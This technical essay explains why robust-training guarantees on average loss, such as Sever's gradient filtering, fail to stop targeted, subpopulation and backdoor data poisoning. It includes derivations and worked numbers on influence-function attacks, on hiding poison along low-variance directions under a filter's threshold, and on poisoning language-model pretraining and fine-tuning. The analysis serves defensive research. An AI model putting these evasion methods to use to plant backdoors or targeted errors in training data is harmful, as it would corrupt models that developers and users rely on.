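# Why robustness guarantees on average loss do not stop targeted and backdoor data poisoning

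## What do robust-training guarantees promise, and what do poisoning attackers want?

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker plants or alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model makes errors that suit the attacker. The attack is practical because developers often gather data from people they cannot vet. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) lists several points of entry, including web pages that bots scrape, messages that strangers send to spam filters and chatbots, and federated learning, in which many users' devices jointly train one model.

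One defense against poisoning is robust training, which limits how far a small malicious share of the training data can shift the model. Several robust methods come with mathematical proofs about the model's average performance on clean data. Many attackers have narrower aims, such as making a filter block one particular email or accept any message that contains a planted phrase. Whether the guarantees protect against these attacks depends on exactly what the theorems promise.

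### Training as minimising an average

The vector w holds the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss fᵢ(w) measures how badly the model does on training example i. In linear regression, where the model predicts a number y from inputs x, the usual loss is ½(w·x − y)². A support vector machine, which is a linear classifier with labels +1 and −1, uses the hinge loss max{0, 1 − y(w·x)}. This loss is zero when the model classifies the example correctly by a large enough margin.

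Honest training and test examples come from the same source, the clean distribution. The developer wants the expected loss over that distribution, the average clean loss F(w), to be small. Nobody can compute F directly, since it averages over every example that might occur, so training minimises the average loss over the n examples at hand. The standard tool is gradient descent. For each example, the per-example gradient ∇fᵢ(w) is the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to the parameters. Each step moves w a little way against the average of these vectors:

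w ← w − η · (1/n) Σᵢ ∇fᵢ(w),

where η is the step size. Training stops when the average gradient is close to zero. Such a parameter setting is an approximate stationary point, where no small change of the parameters lowers the average loss by much.

Each example thus influences the model through its contribution to an average, which a single extreme value can move a long way. If 99 gradients average to zero along some direction and the hundredth is 1,000, the overall average is 10. In high dimensions, a developer can't reliably prevent such shifts by throwing out examples with unusually long gradients. Suppose clean gradients have standard deviation σ in each of d directions. A typical clean gradient then has length of about σ√d, so a poisoned gradient of that length would pass the filter. If poisoned examples make up a share ε of the data and their gradients all point the same way, they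 shift the average by about εσ√d. With d = 10,000 and ε = 1%, the shift is σ, and it grows with the number of parameters.

### What the attacker may do

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) uses the ε-contamination model. First, n examples come from the clean distribution. The attacker then inspects all of them and replaces any εn of them with examples that can have any inputs and labels. The learner receives the resulting set without being told which examples were replaced. The fraction ε is called the contamination fraction, and εn, the number of examples the attacker may change, is the poisoning budget. For a spam filter with 10,000 training messages, ε = 1% means a budget of 100 messages.

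An attacker who can replace examples is stronger than one who can only add them, because replacing an example also deletes the original. With that budget of 100, they could remove every training message from one small bank. In an older, milder model from the statistician Peter Huber, each example comes with probability 1 − ε from the clean distribution and with probability ε from a distribution the attacker chooses. Huber's attacker neither inspects the clean sample nor deletes from it. Gao, Lowy and colleagues (2024) note in *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization* that the replacement model is strictly stronger than Huber's, so a guarantee against replacement is a stronger guarantee.

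### How Sever filters gradients

Sever, the algorithm the paper is named after, wraps around an ordinary training procedure, called the base learner. It relies on the observation that poisoned examples must have large gradients that point systematically in one direction to sway the parameters. These gradients increase the variance of the full set of gradients along that direction, which standard linear algebra can detect.

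1. Train the base learner on the current set of examples and take its parameters w.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on each example at w.
3. Centre the gradients by subtracting their average from each one, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix.
4. Find the top right singular vector v of the matrix, which is the unit vector along which the centred gradients vary most.
5. Give each example a score τᵢ, the square of its centred gradient's projection onto v.
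6. If the scores are low enough, stop and return w. Otherwise remove high-scoring examples and go back to the first step.

In the version that has a proof, the filter draws a random cutoff T uniformly between zero and the largest score and drops every example that scores T or more, so an example's chance of removal is proportional to its score. The stopping rule depends on the gradient spread σ, an upper bound on the standard deviation of clean per-example gradients in any direction. The pseudocode of Diakonikolas and colleagues compares the sum of the scores with a multiple of σ, but their proof requires comparing the average score with about 12σ².

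For example, suppose the filter receives 95 clean examples and 5 poisoned ones, and the clean gradients have standard deviation 1 in each of two directions. The base learner has converged, so all 100 gradients average to zero. Each poisoned gradient is 20 along the first direction and 0 along the second. To balance them, the clean gradients must average −100/95, or about −1.05, along the first direction, so the clean examples alone would still move the model. The poisoned examples score 400 each, and the clean ones score about 2.1 on average. The average over all 100 is 22, which is above the threshold of 12, so the filter acts. It draws a cutoff between 0 and 400, removes all five poisoned examples and, on average, half a clean one, and the base learner retrains on the rest.

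Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018) independently developed a similar method, robust gradient descent, in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*. It robustly estimates the average gradient at every step instead of filtering after the base learner has converged. They proved that, under Huber's model with well-behaved convex losses and unlimited data, the distance between the learned parameters and the best ones is at most on the order of √(ε log p), where p is the number of parameters.

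### The theorem and its corollary

The main result of Diakonikolas and colleagues, their Theorem 2.1, has two conditions. There must be a set of at least (1 − ε)n good examples such that, at every parameter setting w in the allowed domain,

- the covariance matrix of the good examples' gradients is at most σ²I, which means that their variance in any direction is at most σ²;
- the average of the good examples' gradients lies within σ√ε of ∇F(w), the gradient of the average clean loss.

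The first condition rules out clean data so scattered that the filter could not separate large poisoned gradients from clean ones. The second requires the good part of the sample to represent the clean distribution, which it usually does when there is enough data.

Under these conditions, with probability at least 9/10, Sever returns a (γ + O(σ√ε))-approximate stationary point of F, which Diakonikolas and colleagues call an "approximate critical point". This means that no permitted direction of movement lowers the average clean loss at a rate faster than γ + O(σ√ε). The term γ is the amount by which the base learner misses exact stationarity on the data it receives. The term O(σ√ε) is the error due to contamination, where the O hides a constant factor. It does not depend on the number of parameters d. In the earlier case with d = 10,000 and ε = 1%, poison of ordinary length shifted the average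 gradient by σ. At the same ε, σ√ε is 0.1σ for any d.

The probability of 9/10 comes from bounding the number of poisoned examples still in the training set plus the number of clean examples already removed. This total starts at εn or less. Each round of filtering removes, on average, at least as many poisoned examples as clean ones, so the total does not rise in expectation, and the probability that it ever exceeds 10εn is at most 1/10. If the total stays within 10εn, Sever removes at most 11εn examples in all. When it stops, the low scores guarantee that the average gradient of the remaining examples is close to ∇F(w). At ε = 1%, the bound allows the filter to remove clean examples amounting to up to a tenth of the training set.

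A small gradient is a modest achievement in itself. For convex losses, whose graph is bowl-shaped with no false bottoms, it implies more. Corollary 2.3 covers two cases, with r the radius of the allowed parameter domain and w* the best parameters in it:

- if F is convex, then F(w) − F(w*) = O((σ√ε + γ)r);
- if F is also ξ-strongly convex, so that it curves upward at a rate of at least ξ in every direction, then F(w) − F(w*) = O((εσ² + γ²)/ξ).

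The proof bounds how much the loss can fall along the straight line from w to w*. Let δ be the bound on the gradient. If the loss is convex, the slope along the line never exceeds δ in size, so the loss falls by at most δ times the line's length. If the loss is strongly convex, the slope must also change at a rate of at least ξ. Since the slope stays between −δ and δ, the line is at most 2δ/ξ long and the loss falls by at most 2δ²/ξ. The squaring matters when contamination is light. Going from 4% contamination to 1% halves the corruption term in the convex bound and quarters it in the strongly convex one.

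The bounds can be loose in practice. For support vector machines with hinge loss, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a bound on excess loss of order ε^(1/4), where ε is the contaminated fraction of the data. At 1% contamination, this is about 0.32, ignoring constant factors. For comparison, a classifier with all parameters at zero has a hinge loss of exactly 1.

The quantifiers need care. The theorem holds for every attacker within the budget, whatever the poison looks like. Its conclusion, however, concerns ∇F(w), an expectation over the clean distribution, and the corollary's concerns F(w), another expectation over the same distribution. No individual input x appears in either. A promise to protect individual predictions would have a different form: for every poisoned training set within the budget, the prediction on this x stays the same. Neither result contains a statement of that kind,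 and neither covers inputs that the clean distribution never produces.

### Where the theory has gone since

Later work has sharpened the bounds, but they still concern average loss. Gao and colleagues found an error in Sever's sample-size analysis. They also criticised its assumptions that every individual loss function is smooth and that the deviations of individual losses from the average have limited slopes. Some simple problems with unbounded data violate these assumptions even though their average loss is smooth. Their own algorithm requires smoothness only of the average loss F. It reaches the same corruption error, of order Dσ√ε for a parameter domain of diameter D, with on the order of d/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors. They also proved a matching lower bound, which shows that under these assumptions no method can improve the guarantee on average loss by more than logarithmic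 factors. A developer who finds the existing guarantee too weak against some attack therefore cannot hope for much from a tighter bound of the same type, and would need different assumptions or a guarantee on something other than average loss.

The guarantee is weaker for neural networks because their losses are not convex. The theorem still applies if its conditions hold, but the corollary does not, so the guarantee is only that the average gradient is small. Li, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2024) note in *Robust Second-Order Nonconvex Optimization and Its Application to Low Rank Matrix Sensing* that points with a small gradient can be bad solutions. At a saddle point, for instance, the gradient is zero even though moving in some directions would lower the loss. Their algorithm robustly estimates the second derivatives as well as the gradient, and it finds points with a small gradient where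 the loss has almost no downward curvature in any direction. In several well-studied problems, every point with exactly zero gradient and no downward curvature is a global optimum. However, the algorithm needs a sample size that grows with the square of the number of parameters, which is infeasible for a large network, and its guarantee still covers only the average loss.

Research on the general approach continues. *On the Benefits of Accelerated Optimization in Robust and Private Estimation* (2025) uses the gradient estimator of Prasad and colleagues. Haddock, Ma and Rebrova (2026) filter by loss instead of by gradient in *Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent*. At each step, their method samples a few examples and updates on one chosen at random from those with lower losses. They prove that it converges quickly under convexity when the samples are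 large enough.

### What Sever's own tests measured

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested a simpler version of Sever than the one in the theorem. It runs for a fixed number of rounds and deletes a fixed share of examples in each, those with the highest scores, with no random cutoff and no stopping rule. Their attacker was also weaker than the theorem allows, since it could add examples but not remove any.

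The spam test used emails from the Enron corpus, with 4,137 training messages, 1,035 test messages and 5,116 features, and a support vector machine as the base learner. An existing attack algorithm, run with 96 different settings, generated the poison. Without poison, the test error was 3%. At 1% contamination, the highest test error any attack caused against Sever was 7.34%. The comparison methods, most of which removed examples by a cruder score such as loss or gradient length, had worst errors between 13.43% and 20.48%.

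At 3% contamination Sever's worst error rose to 13.53%, because Sever can remove an example only when its gradient stands out at the current parameters. After the first round of training, the model classified some poisoned messages correctly with zero hinge loss, so their gradients were also zero and the filter could not detect them. The model began to misclassify these messages only after the filter had removed other poisoned ones, and their scores then rose sharply. Six of the attacks worked this way, and a third round of filtering reduced the error on all six to 7.4% or less.

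The second real dataset came from drug discovery and had 4,084 data points with 410 features. The task was to predict protein activity with ridge regression, which is linear regression plus a penalty on large parameters. The attacker tries to drive the model to w = 0, so that it predicts zero for everything. At w = 0 the gradients of the clean examples sum to −Σ yᵢxᵢ. The attacker gives each of m poisoned examples the input (1/(αm)) Σ yᵢxᵢ and the label −β. Their gradients then sum to (β/α) Σ yᵢxᵢ, which cancels the clean sum when α = β. The penalty adds nothing at w = 0, so training settles there. By tuning α and β separately, Diakonikolas and colleagues kept the attack effective while hiding the poisoned examples from the defenses they compared with Sever. With 10% contamination, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, against 1.51 to 2.33 for the other methods and 1.23 on clean data.

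These are good results, and they include attacks with settings chosen specifically to hurt Sever. But all the attacks aimed to raise overall test error, and the experiments measured success the same way. An error of 7.34% on 1,035 messages is about 76 mistakes, compared with about 31 for the unpoisoned model. The error rate is the same whichever 76 messages are misclassified, so an attacker who wanted one particular message misclassified could not tell from the rate whether the attack had succeeded.

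### Four goals for an attacker

In 2008, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, demonstrated both broad and narrow attacks on SpamBayes, a filter that learns which words are typical of spam. In the broad attack, an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter useless. As Goldblum and colleagues describe it, the attacker fills messages that will be labeled "spam" with words from legitimate mail. The filter learns to associate ordinary words with spam and begins to reject ordinary messages. The narrower, focused attacks stopped a victim from receiving specific emails.

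Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, give a vocabulary that separates such aims. They divide inputs into those on which the attacker wants errors and those on which the attacker wants the model to go on working. Target damage is the accuracy lost on the first group, and collateral damage is the accuracy lost on the second. Formally, let A(D) be the model that a learning algorithm A produces from clean data D, let A(D ∪ P) be the model it produces after the attacker adds the poisoned set P, and let T be the set of inputs under attack. Then

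target damage = Pr[A(D ∪ P) errs on x | x in T] − Pr[A(D) errs on x | x in T],

and collateral damage is the same difference for x outside T. Suppose a clean filter wrongly blocks 3% of one supplier's invoices and a poisoned one blocks 60%, while the error rate on all other mail goes from 3.0% to 3.2%. The target damage is 57 percentage points and the collateral damage 0.2. Most attackers with a narrow aim want the second number near zero, since a filter that visibly stops working soon gets retrained or replaced.

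The choice of inputs to attack yields four goals.

| Goal | Inputs on which the attacker wants errors | Inputs on which accuracy should hold | In a spam filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability attack | All clean inputs | None | So much real mail disappears that the user turns the filter off |
| Subpopulation attack | One kind of natural input, including future examples the attacker has never seen | All other clean inputs | Every invoice from one supplier goes to the spam folder |
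| Targeted attack | One or a few chosen inputs, which the attacker does not alter | All other clean inputs | One competitor's bid never arrives |
| Backdoor attack | Any input that carries a trigger, a pattern the attacker has chosen | All clean inputs | Any spam with a certain odd phrase reaches the inbox |

Jagielski and colleagues place targeted, subpopulation and availability attacks on one scale. A subpopulation attack becomes a targeted attack if the set under attack shrinks to a single input, and an availability attack if it grows to cover everything. (They also ran Sever against subpopulation attacks and found its protection limited.) Backdoor attacks do not fit on this scale. Their target inputs are clean inputs with a trigger added, which come from a different distribution, and collateral damage is measured over all clean inputs. Unlike the other attacks, a backdoor attack also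 requires someone to add the trigger to the input when the model is in use. The taxonomy of NIST, the US standards agency, also lists availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning separately, alongside model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model itself.

Different goals can also require different amounts of poisoned data. Jagielski and colleagues wrote that the availability and backdoor attacks published by then needed to poison a relatively large share of the training data, for example 10% or 20%. Targeted attacks on neural networks trained from scratch needed on the order of 50 poisoned examples per target. Fifty examples are 0.1% of a training set of 50,000 images, a tenth of the contamination that Sever withstood in the spam test.

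An availability attacker has to make the model worse on clean data overall, and for convex losses the corollary caps the average clean loss. The other three attackers prefer to leave that average unchanged. Does the theorem rule out any of their goals?

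## Why can one prediction change while the average loss barely moves?

The theorem does not rule out a targeted attack, for two reasons. First, a rare input contributes little to the average loss, so a model can fail on it while barely changing the average. Second, when poisoned data shifts the parameters slightly, the average clean loss rises with the square of the shift, while the loss on a chosen input can rise in proportion to the shift.

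### The weight of a rare input

Take two models, w and w′, that behave identically except on a set S of inputs. Suppose that a clean example falls in S with probability p, and that the loss on any example lies between 0 and B. Outside S the losses are equal and cancel. Inside S they differ by at most B, so

|F(w′) − F(w)| ≤ pB.

If S contains one clean input in 10,000 and the largest possible loss is 5, the two averages differ by at most 0.0001 × 5 = 0.0005. This is true even if w is right on every input in S and w′ is wrong on every one. (The hinge and squared losses have no fixed maximum, but bounded inputs and parameters give them one.)

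In the strongly convex case of Sever's corollary, with σ = ξ = 1 and 1% contamination, the permitted excess loss is about 0.01, ignoring constants, which is enough for twenty such sets. A test set is also unlikely to reveal the difference. Of the 1,035 test messages in Sever's spam experiment, an average of 0.1 would come from S, and there is a 90% chance that none would. For a single email, p is usually even smaller, since few messages recur word for word.

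A low average does limit how many inputs can go badly wrong. Losses are never negative, so Markov's inequality gives

Pr[loss ≥ t] ≤ F(w)/t.

A linear classifier misclassifies an example only if the hinge loss on that example is at least 1, so an average hinge loss of 0.05 means that the classifier gets at most 5% of inputs wrong. But this bound limits only the total probability of the misclassified inputs. A model with a loss of 1 on 5% of inputs and zero on the rest has an average loss of 0.05, whichever inputs make up the 5%.

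A misclassified input of probability p adds at least p to the average hinge loss, so we can be sure from the average alone that the input is classified correctly only if the average is below p. For p = 0.0001, Sever's bound on excess hinge loss, about 0.32 at 1% contamination before constants, is more than 3,000 times too large.

This calculation shows that the guarantee is compatible with a successful attack, but not that training on poisoned data would ever produce w′. In a linear classifier, for instance, changing a parameter affects every input that uses the corresponding feature. The other argument starts from the poison's effect on the parameters.

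### Linear damage at a quadratic price

The clean optimum w₀ is the parameter setting that minimises the average clean loss. The average gradient there is zero, but the gradients on individual inputs are usually nonzero and cancel when averaged.

A model with one parameter, w, shows the effect. Let the loss on a data point x be ½(w − x)², and let half the clean points lie at −1 and half at +1. The best w is 0, where the average loss is 0.5 and the gradients on the two groups are +1 and −1. An attacker then makes 1% of the training data equal to 5. The best fit is the mean, so w moves to 0.05. The loss on points at −1 rises to 0.55125, the loss on points at +1 falls to 0.45125, and the average clean loss rises to 0.50125. The increase in loss at −1 is 41 times the increase in the average clean loss.

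Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, prove a general law for the average loss. They use a mixture like Huber's, so training minimises (1 − ε)F(w) + εQ(w), where F is the average loss on clean data and Q is the average loss on the poison distribution. They assume that F and Q are analytic near w₀, meaning that power series describe them there, and that w₀ is a nondegenerate optimum of F, meaning that F curves upward in every direction there. Let H be the Hessian of F at w₀ (its matrix of second derivatives), and let g = ∇Q(w₀) − ∇F(w₀). Since ∇F(w₀) is zero, g is the average gradient of the poison at w₀.

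1. At the poisoned optimum w_ε the total gradient is zero: (1 − ε)∇F(w_ε) + ε∇Q(w_ε) = 0.
2. Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives H(dw/dε) + g = 0.
3. The parameters therefore move by w_ε − w₀ = −εH⁻¹g, plus terms of order ε².
4. Expanding the clean loss around w₀, the first-order term vanishes because the gradient there is zero. What remains is a rise of (ε²/2) gᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹g, plus terms of order ε³.

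G is the Hessian of the clean evaluation loss, which must also have its minimum at w₀. If training and evaluation use the same loss, G = H.

Halder and colleagues study untargeted poisoning and derive no result for a chosen input. The extra step is short. Let ℓₜ be the loss on the target. By the chain rule, the same parameter shift changes it by

ℓₜ(w_ε) − ℓₜ(w₀) = −ε ∇ℓₜ(w₀)ᵀH⁻¹g,

plus terms of order ε². Nothing in the definition of w₀ forces ∇ℓₜ(w₀) to be zero, so the leading term is linear in ε.

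For example, suppose H and G are both the identity matrix, g has length 5 and the target's gradient has length 10. The attacker does best when the poison gradient points directly opposite the target's. At 1% contamination, the parameters move by 0.01 × 5 = 0.05. The average clean loss rises by ½ × 0.05² = 0.00125, and the target's loss rises by 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. The leading terms at other contamination fractions are as follows.

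| Contamination fraction | Parameter shift | Rise in average clean loss | Rise in target's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.00125 | 0.5 |
| 0.25% | 0.0125 | 0.00008 | 0.125 |

The target's loss rises 100 times as much as the average in the first row and 1,600 times as much in the last. An increase of 0.5 can be enough to reverse a prediction. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct label, so when it rises from 0.5 to 1.0, that probability falls from 61% to 37%.

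Perfect alignment is unlikely by chance, but an attacker can arrange it in a linear classifier. Two random directions in 10,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.01, which would cut the effect on the target from 0.5 to 0.005. In a linear classifier, however, each per-example gradient is a multiple of the input, so a copy of the target with the wrong label has a gradient directly opposite the target's own.

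The curvature also matters. Suppose the clean data vary little along some direction, so the curvature there is 0.1 instead of 1. A poison gradient of only 0.5 then moves the parameters by 0.01 × 0.5/0.1 = 0.05, as before. If the target's gradient lies along that direction, its loss again rises by 0.5, but the average clean loss rises by just 0.000125.

A limit on average loss also implies a limit on the target's loss. If the average may rise by c, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the first-order change in the target's loss can be as large as √(2c · ∇ℓₜᵀG⁻¹∇ℓₜ). With the numbers above, c = 0.01 permits a rise of 1.4. Because this limit grows with the square root of c, a guarantee a hundred times tighter would still permit a rise of 0.14. Gradient filtering restricts εg, and therefore the shift, but does not reduce the shift to zero.

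### Influence functions, and attacks built on them

The expression −∇ℓₜᵀH⁻¹g is an influence function, a tool that statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s to find the data points that most affect a fitted model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to modern machine learning, with g as the gradient of a single training example. Giving that example a little extra weight changes the loss on a test input by the extra weight times the influence. Removing the example from a set of n changes its weight by −1/n.

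Koh and Liang checked the formula by removing examples and retraining. For logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes in the loss on a test image matched closely. For a small neural network whose training had not converged, the correlation was still 0.86.

Koh and Liang then used influence to construct attacks. To distinguish dogs from fish, they took a pretrained image network and retrained only its top layer on 1,800 images. The model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of the 591, they looked for changes to training images, too small to see, that would reverse the prediction. Changing one training image was enough for 335 of them, or 57%. Changing two worked for 77%, and changing ten, or 0.56% of the training set, worked for all but one. They observed that the attack pushed training images in directions of low variance,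 where the formula predicts the largest response.

The method also works on networks trained in full, though less strongly. In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) edited 100 of 45,000 small photographs, using an approximate influence formula to choose both the images and the edits. They then repeated the last of ten training passes. For each of 200 test images, they tried to make the model predict each of ten classes, using a separate trial for each class. The target class's probability rose in all 2,000 trials, and the share of trials in which the model predicted that class rose from 10% to 37%. The share started at 10% because one of the ten classes was already the model's prediction for each image. The effect weakened with longer retraining. In a small language model, similar edits shifted probabilities but changed which word ranked higher at only 0.1% of positions.

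A developer has some control over the linear term. In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) gradually increased the weight of backdoor examples in training and measured the loss on inputs with the trigger. The initial slope of that loss is a sum of influence functions, one for each pair of a poisoned training example and a triggered test input. A stronger penalty on large parameters adds curvature, which makes H⁻¹ smaller and the slope shallower. Cinà and colleagues found settings at which their models were accurate on clean data and the backdoor did not work. So the slope can be small in practice, but the average clean loss is not the cause.

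### Does changing one prediction disturb its neighbours?

A smooth model cannot change its output at only one point, so an attack on one email should also change the predictions for similar emails, perhaps enough of them to affect the average loss noticeably. For example, Koh and Liang targeted 30 photographs of the same dog at once, and one altered training image reversed the prediction on 16 of them.

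In the probability-mass argument, p must therefore cover every input whose prediction changes. If those are 0.1% of inputs and B is 5, the bound is 0.005, half of the 0.01 that the corollary permitted earlier. How far a change spreads depends on the model. *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks* (2019) introduces the term "locally elastic" for a classifier in which a training step on one input mainly changes the predictions on similar inputs. Linear classifiers lack this property, so a step on one input can change the prediction on a distant one. Neural networks tend to have it, and *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets* (2021) found that in classification it appears long before the network reaches its final accuracy.

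The linear-versus-quadratic argument also holds when all the predictions change, as they do in the one-parameter example. The first-order increases and decreases in loss still cancel in the average.

Neighbours do give some protection, though. In linear regression, the average clean loss rises by exactly half the mean squared change in the predictions. Suppose inputs like the target have total probability p and the predictions on all of them change by m. The average clean loss must then rise by at least ½pm², so a permitted rise of c limits m to √(2c/p). With c = 0.00125, predictions on inputs that make up a tenth of the data can change by at most 0.16. For inputs that make up one part in 10,000, the limit is 5, which is more than enough to reverse any prediction between −1 and +1. The objection therefore holds for common inputs but largely fails for rare targets.

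### When the loss does not follow the quadratic law

The quadratic law requires a nondegenerate optimum and a smooth dependence on ε, but real training may satisfy neither condition. The hinge loss, for example, has a kink, and Koh and Liang found that influence functions greatly overestimated the effect of removing examples from a support vector machine. When they replaced the hinge with a smooth curve in the influence formula, the correlation between predicted and true changes rose to 0.95.

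Language models depart from the quadratic law. Halder and colleagues trained models of about 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with poisoned conversations, in which the replies were either random characters or French translations of English documents. The conversations carried a trigger, but the researchers did not measure whether it worked. They compared each model with a clean one of the same size, training length and schedule, and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, where perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. The increase followed a power law, Cεᵃ, with a non-integer exponent a that drifted during training and varied with model size, whereas the assumptions of the quadratic law allow only integer exponents.

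One assumption is that the clean model is at the minimum of the evaluation loss. If it is not, for instance because training stopped early, the average gradient is not zero and the average clean loss gains its own term linear in ε. This term narrows the gap between the target and the average, although Halder and colleagues conclude that it does not explain the fractional exponents of their larger models. In the worked example, an average gradient of length 0.1 would add at most 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 to the average clean loss, compared with 0.5 for the target. The target's loss still rises far more, but the ratio of the two increases no longer grows without limit as ε shrinks. An attacker can also avoid the new term by moving the parameters at right angles to the average gradient, unless the target's gradient lies along the same line.

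Halder and colleagues obtain fractional exponents from a different mechanism. They analyse a learner that clips extreme values in heavy-tailed data and sets the clipping threshold according to ε. A higher threshold keeps more of the clean signal but also gives the poison more influence. Balancing these effects makes the parameters move in proportion to ε^(a/2) and the average clean loss rise in proportion to εᵃ. If a = 1.5, then at ε = 0.01 the two factors are 0.032 and 0.001, larger than the 0.01 and 0.0001 under the quadratic law. The target's loss still scales as the square root of the average loss. They hypothesise, for modelling purposes, that stopping training after a finite time acts like such a threshold in language models.

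The average clean loss rises most in their model when there are few clean examples per parameter. The exponent can then fall below 1, so the loss rises faster than linearly at small ε and the square-root relation no longer helps. The probability-mass bound still applies because it doesn't require smoothness. Each example in this model involves only one of P equally common parameters. An attacker who poisoned the examples for a single parameter would affect 1/P of inputs and, with losses capped at B, could raise the average loss by at most B/P.

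The influence formula also requires the inverse of H, which does not exist at a degenerate optimum. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes the usual fix, which is to replace H with an approximation that has no negative curvature and add a small positive constant to the curvature in every direction. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the inverse by using a probability distribution over parameter settings near the trained model. It shows that the first-order response of a test loss to a training example is minus the covariance of the two losses under that distribution. The loss at a chosen input can therefore have a linear response even when H has no inverse.

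The formula may not predict that response accurately in a large model. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence scores to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples for four language models, aiming to change how often the models declined to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses in the same examples changed the behaviour strongly in either direction, and the changes stayed concentrated on related behaviour. Narrow changes are therefore possible in these models even where the linear formula poorly predicts their size.

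The effect of poisoning need not be linear in ε either. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports how often models preferred an answer promoted in poisoned public discussions. In a model with 65 million parameters, this preference rose by 18.6 percentage points when poison made up 0.1% of the training tokens, by 9.5 points at 0.01% and by 3.0 points at 0.001%. If the effect had shrunk in proportion to the amount of poison, the rise at 0.001% would have been only 0.2 points.

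## How much influence can poisoned data keep after gradient filtering?

Gradients vary even among clean examples, so a filter that removes examples for excess variation must allow some. Poisoned examples whose gradients add only a moderate amount of variation therefore stay in the training set and still influence the model's parameters.

### The shift that a threshold allows

Suppose an attacker shifts a fraction ε of the gradients by a distance D along one direction, v, and the poisoned gradients otherwise look like clean ones.

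1. The average gradient moves by εD along v.
2. The variance along v rises by ε(1 − ε)D², which is the variance of a quantity that equals D with probability ε and zero otherwise.
3. If D = σ/√ε, the average moves by σ√ε and the variance rises by (1 − ε)σ², slightly less than σ².

If the clean variance along v was σ², the total is now just under 2σ². Sever stops filtering once the average score, which is this variance, falls below about 12σ², so it keeps every poisoned example. More generally, a threshold of cσ² allows a shift of about σ√((c − 1)ε). With c = 12 and 1% contamination, the shift is about 0.33σ.

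The same calculation limits the attacker. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* that to move the average by δ, the poison must add variance of roughly δ²/ε along some direction. No arrangement of the poison can therefore move the average by much more than σ√ε without being filtered out.

A lower threshold would shrink the constant but could not bring the shift to zero. Suppose that along v nearly all gradients are zero and a fraction ε of them equal σ/√ε. The true mean is about σ√ε if these nonzero gradients come from honest but unusual users, and zero if an attacker planted them. The clean variance is at most σ² in both cases and the learner receives identical data, so any estimate is wrong by at least σ√ε/2 in one of them.

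Better-behaved clean data reduce this ambiguity but do not remove it. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) applies the same construction to a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, placing a share ε of the points at √log(1/ε). At 1% contamination, these points lie only 2.1 standard deviations from the centre, move the mean by 0.021 and raise the variance by less than 5%. Even a filter with its threshold set 5% above the true variance would therefore allow about a fifth of the shift σ√ε. Diakonikolas and colleagues would have preferred an error close to ε instead of √ε, but the methods they knew of required either strong assumptions, such as Gaussian data, or heavy computation.

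The attacker can also exploit the fact that gradients vary more in some directions than in others. The gradient spread σ is an upper bound over all directions, and Diakonikolas and colleagues observe that real data often have a few directions of large variance and many of small variance. Let s be the standard deviation of clean gradients along v, with s well below σ. If the noisiest direction has variance σ², the attacker can displace the poison by up to about √((σ² − s²)/ε) before v becomes the direction of greatest variance. Until then, Sever scores examples along a different direction, where the poison looks ordinary. With s = σ/2 and ε = 1%, the displacement can reach 8.7σ, which shifts the average by 0.087σ. The simplified version of Sever used in the experiments scores examples the same way, so it has the same weakness.

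### Why gradient length does not reveal the poison

In high dimensions, displacing a gradient by σ/√ε barely changes its length, even though this displacement is ten standard deviations at 1% contamination.

In the earlier case of 10,000 parameters with σ = 1, clean gradients have lengths of about 100, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. A poisoned gradient with the same random variation plus a displacement of 10 has a typical length of √(100² + 10²) ≈ 100.5. This is less than one standard deviation above the clean average, so a filter that removed the longest gradients would remove mostly clean ones. Projecting the gradients onto v would clearly separate the poisoned ones, but the defender has to find v first.

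In the regression tests of Diakonikolas and colleagues, most of the cruder filters produced a higher error than no filtering, because they mainly removed clean data and so increased the influence of the remaining poison.

Methods that treat each parameter separately, for example by taking the median of each coordinate, have a related weakness. An attacker can shift each of the d coordinates by a small amount a, which moves the whole vector by a√d. Lee and colleagues point out that modern networks typically have more than 2³⁰ parameters, for which √d is over 32,000. Filtering along the direction of greatest variance avoids this factor and leaves the σ√ε term.

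### From a shifted gradient to a changed prediction

As in the influence calculation, the parameters settle where the clean gradients balance the poison's pull, which is now σ√ε. If the average clean loss has curvature λ along v, this happens at a distance from the clean optimum of

Δ = σ√ε/λ,

and the average clean loss rises by ½λΔ² = σ²ε/(2λ). To first order, the loss on a chosen input can rise by the length of its own gradient times Δ, if the attacker picks v to lie along that gradient. If training converges fully, Sever's proof for strongly convex losses limits the distance to the same order, so a better proof could improve only the constant.

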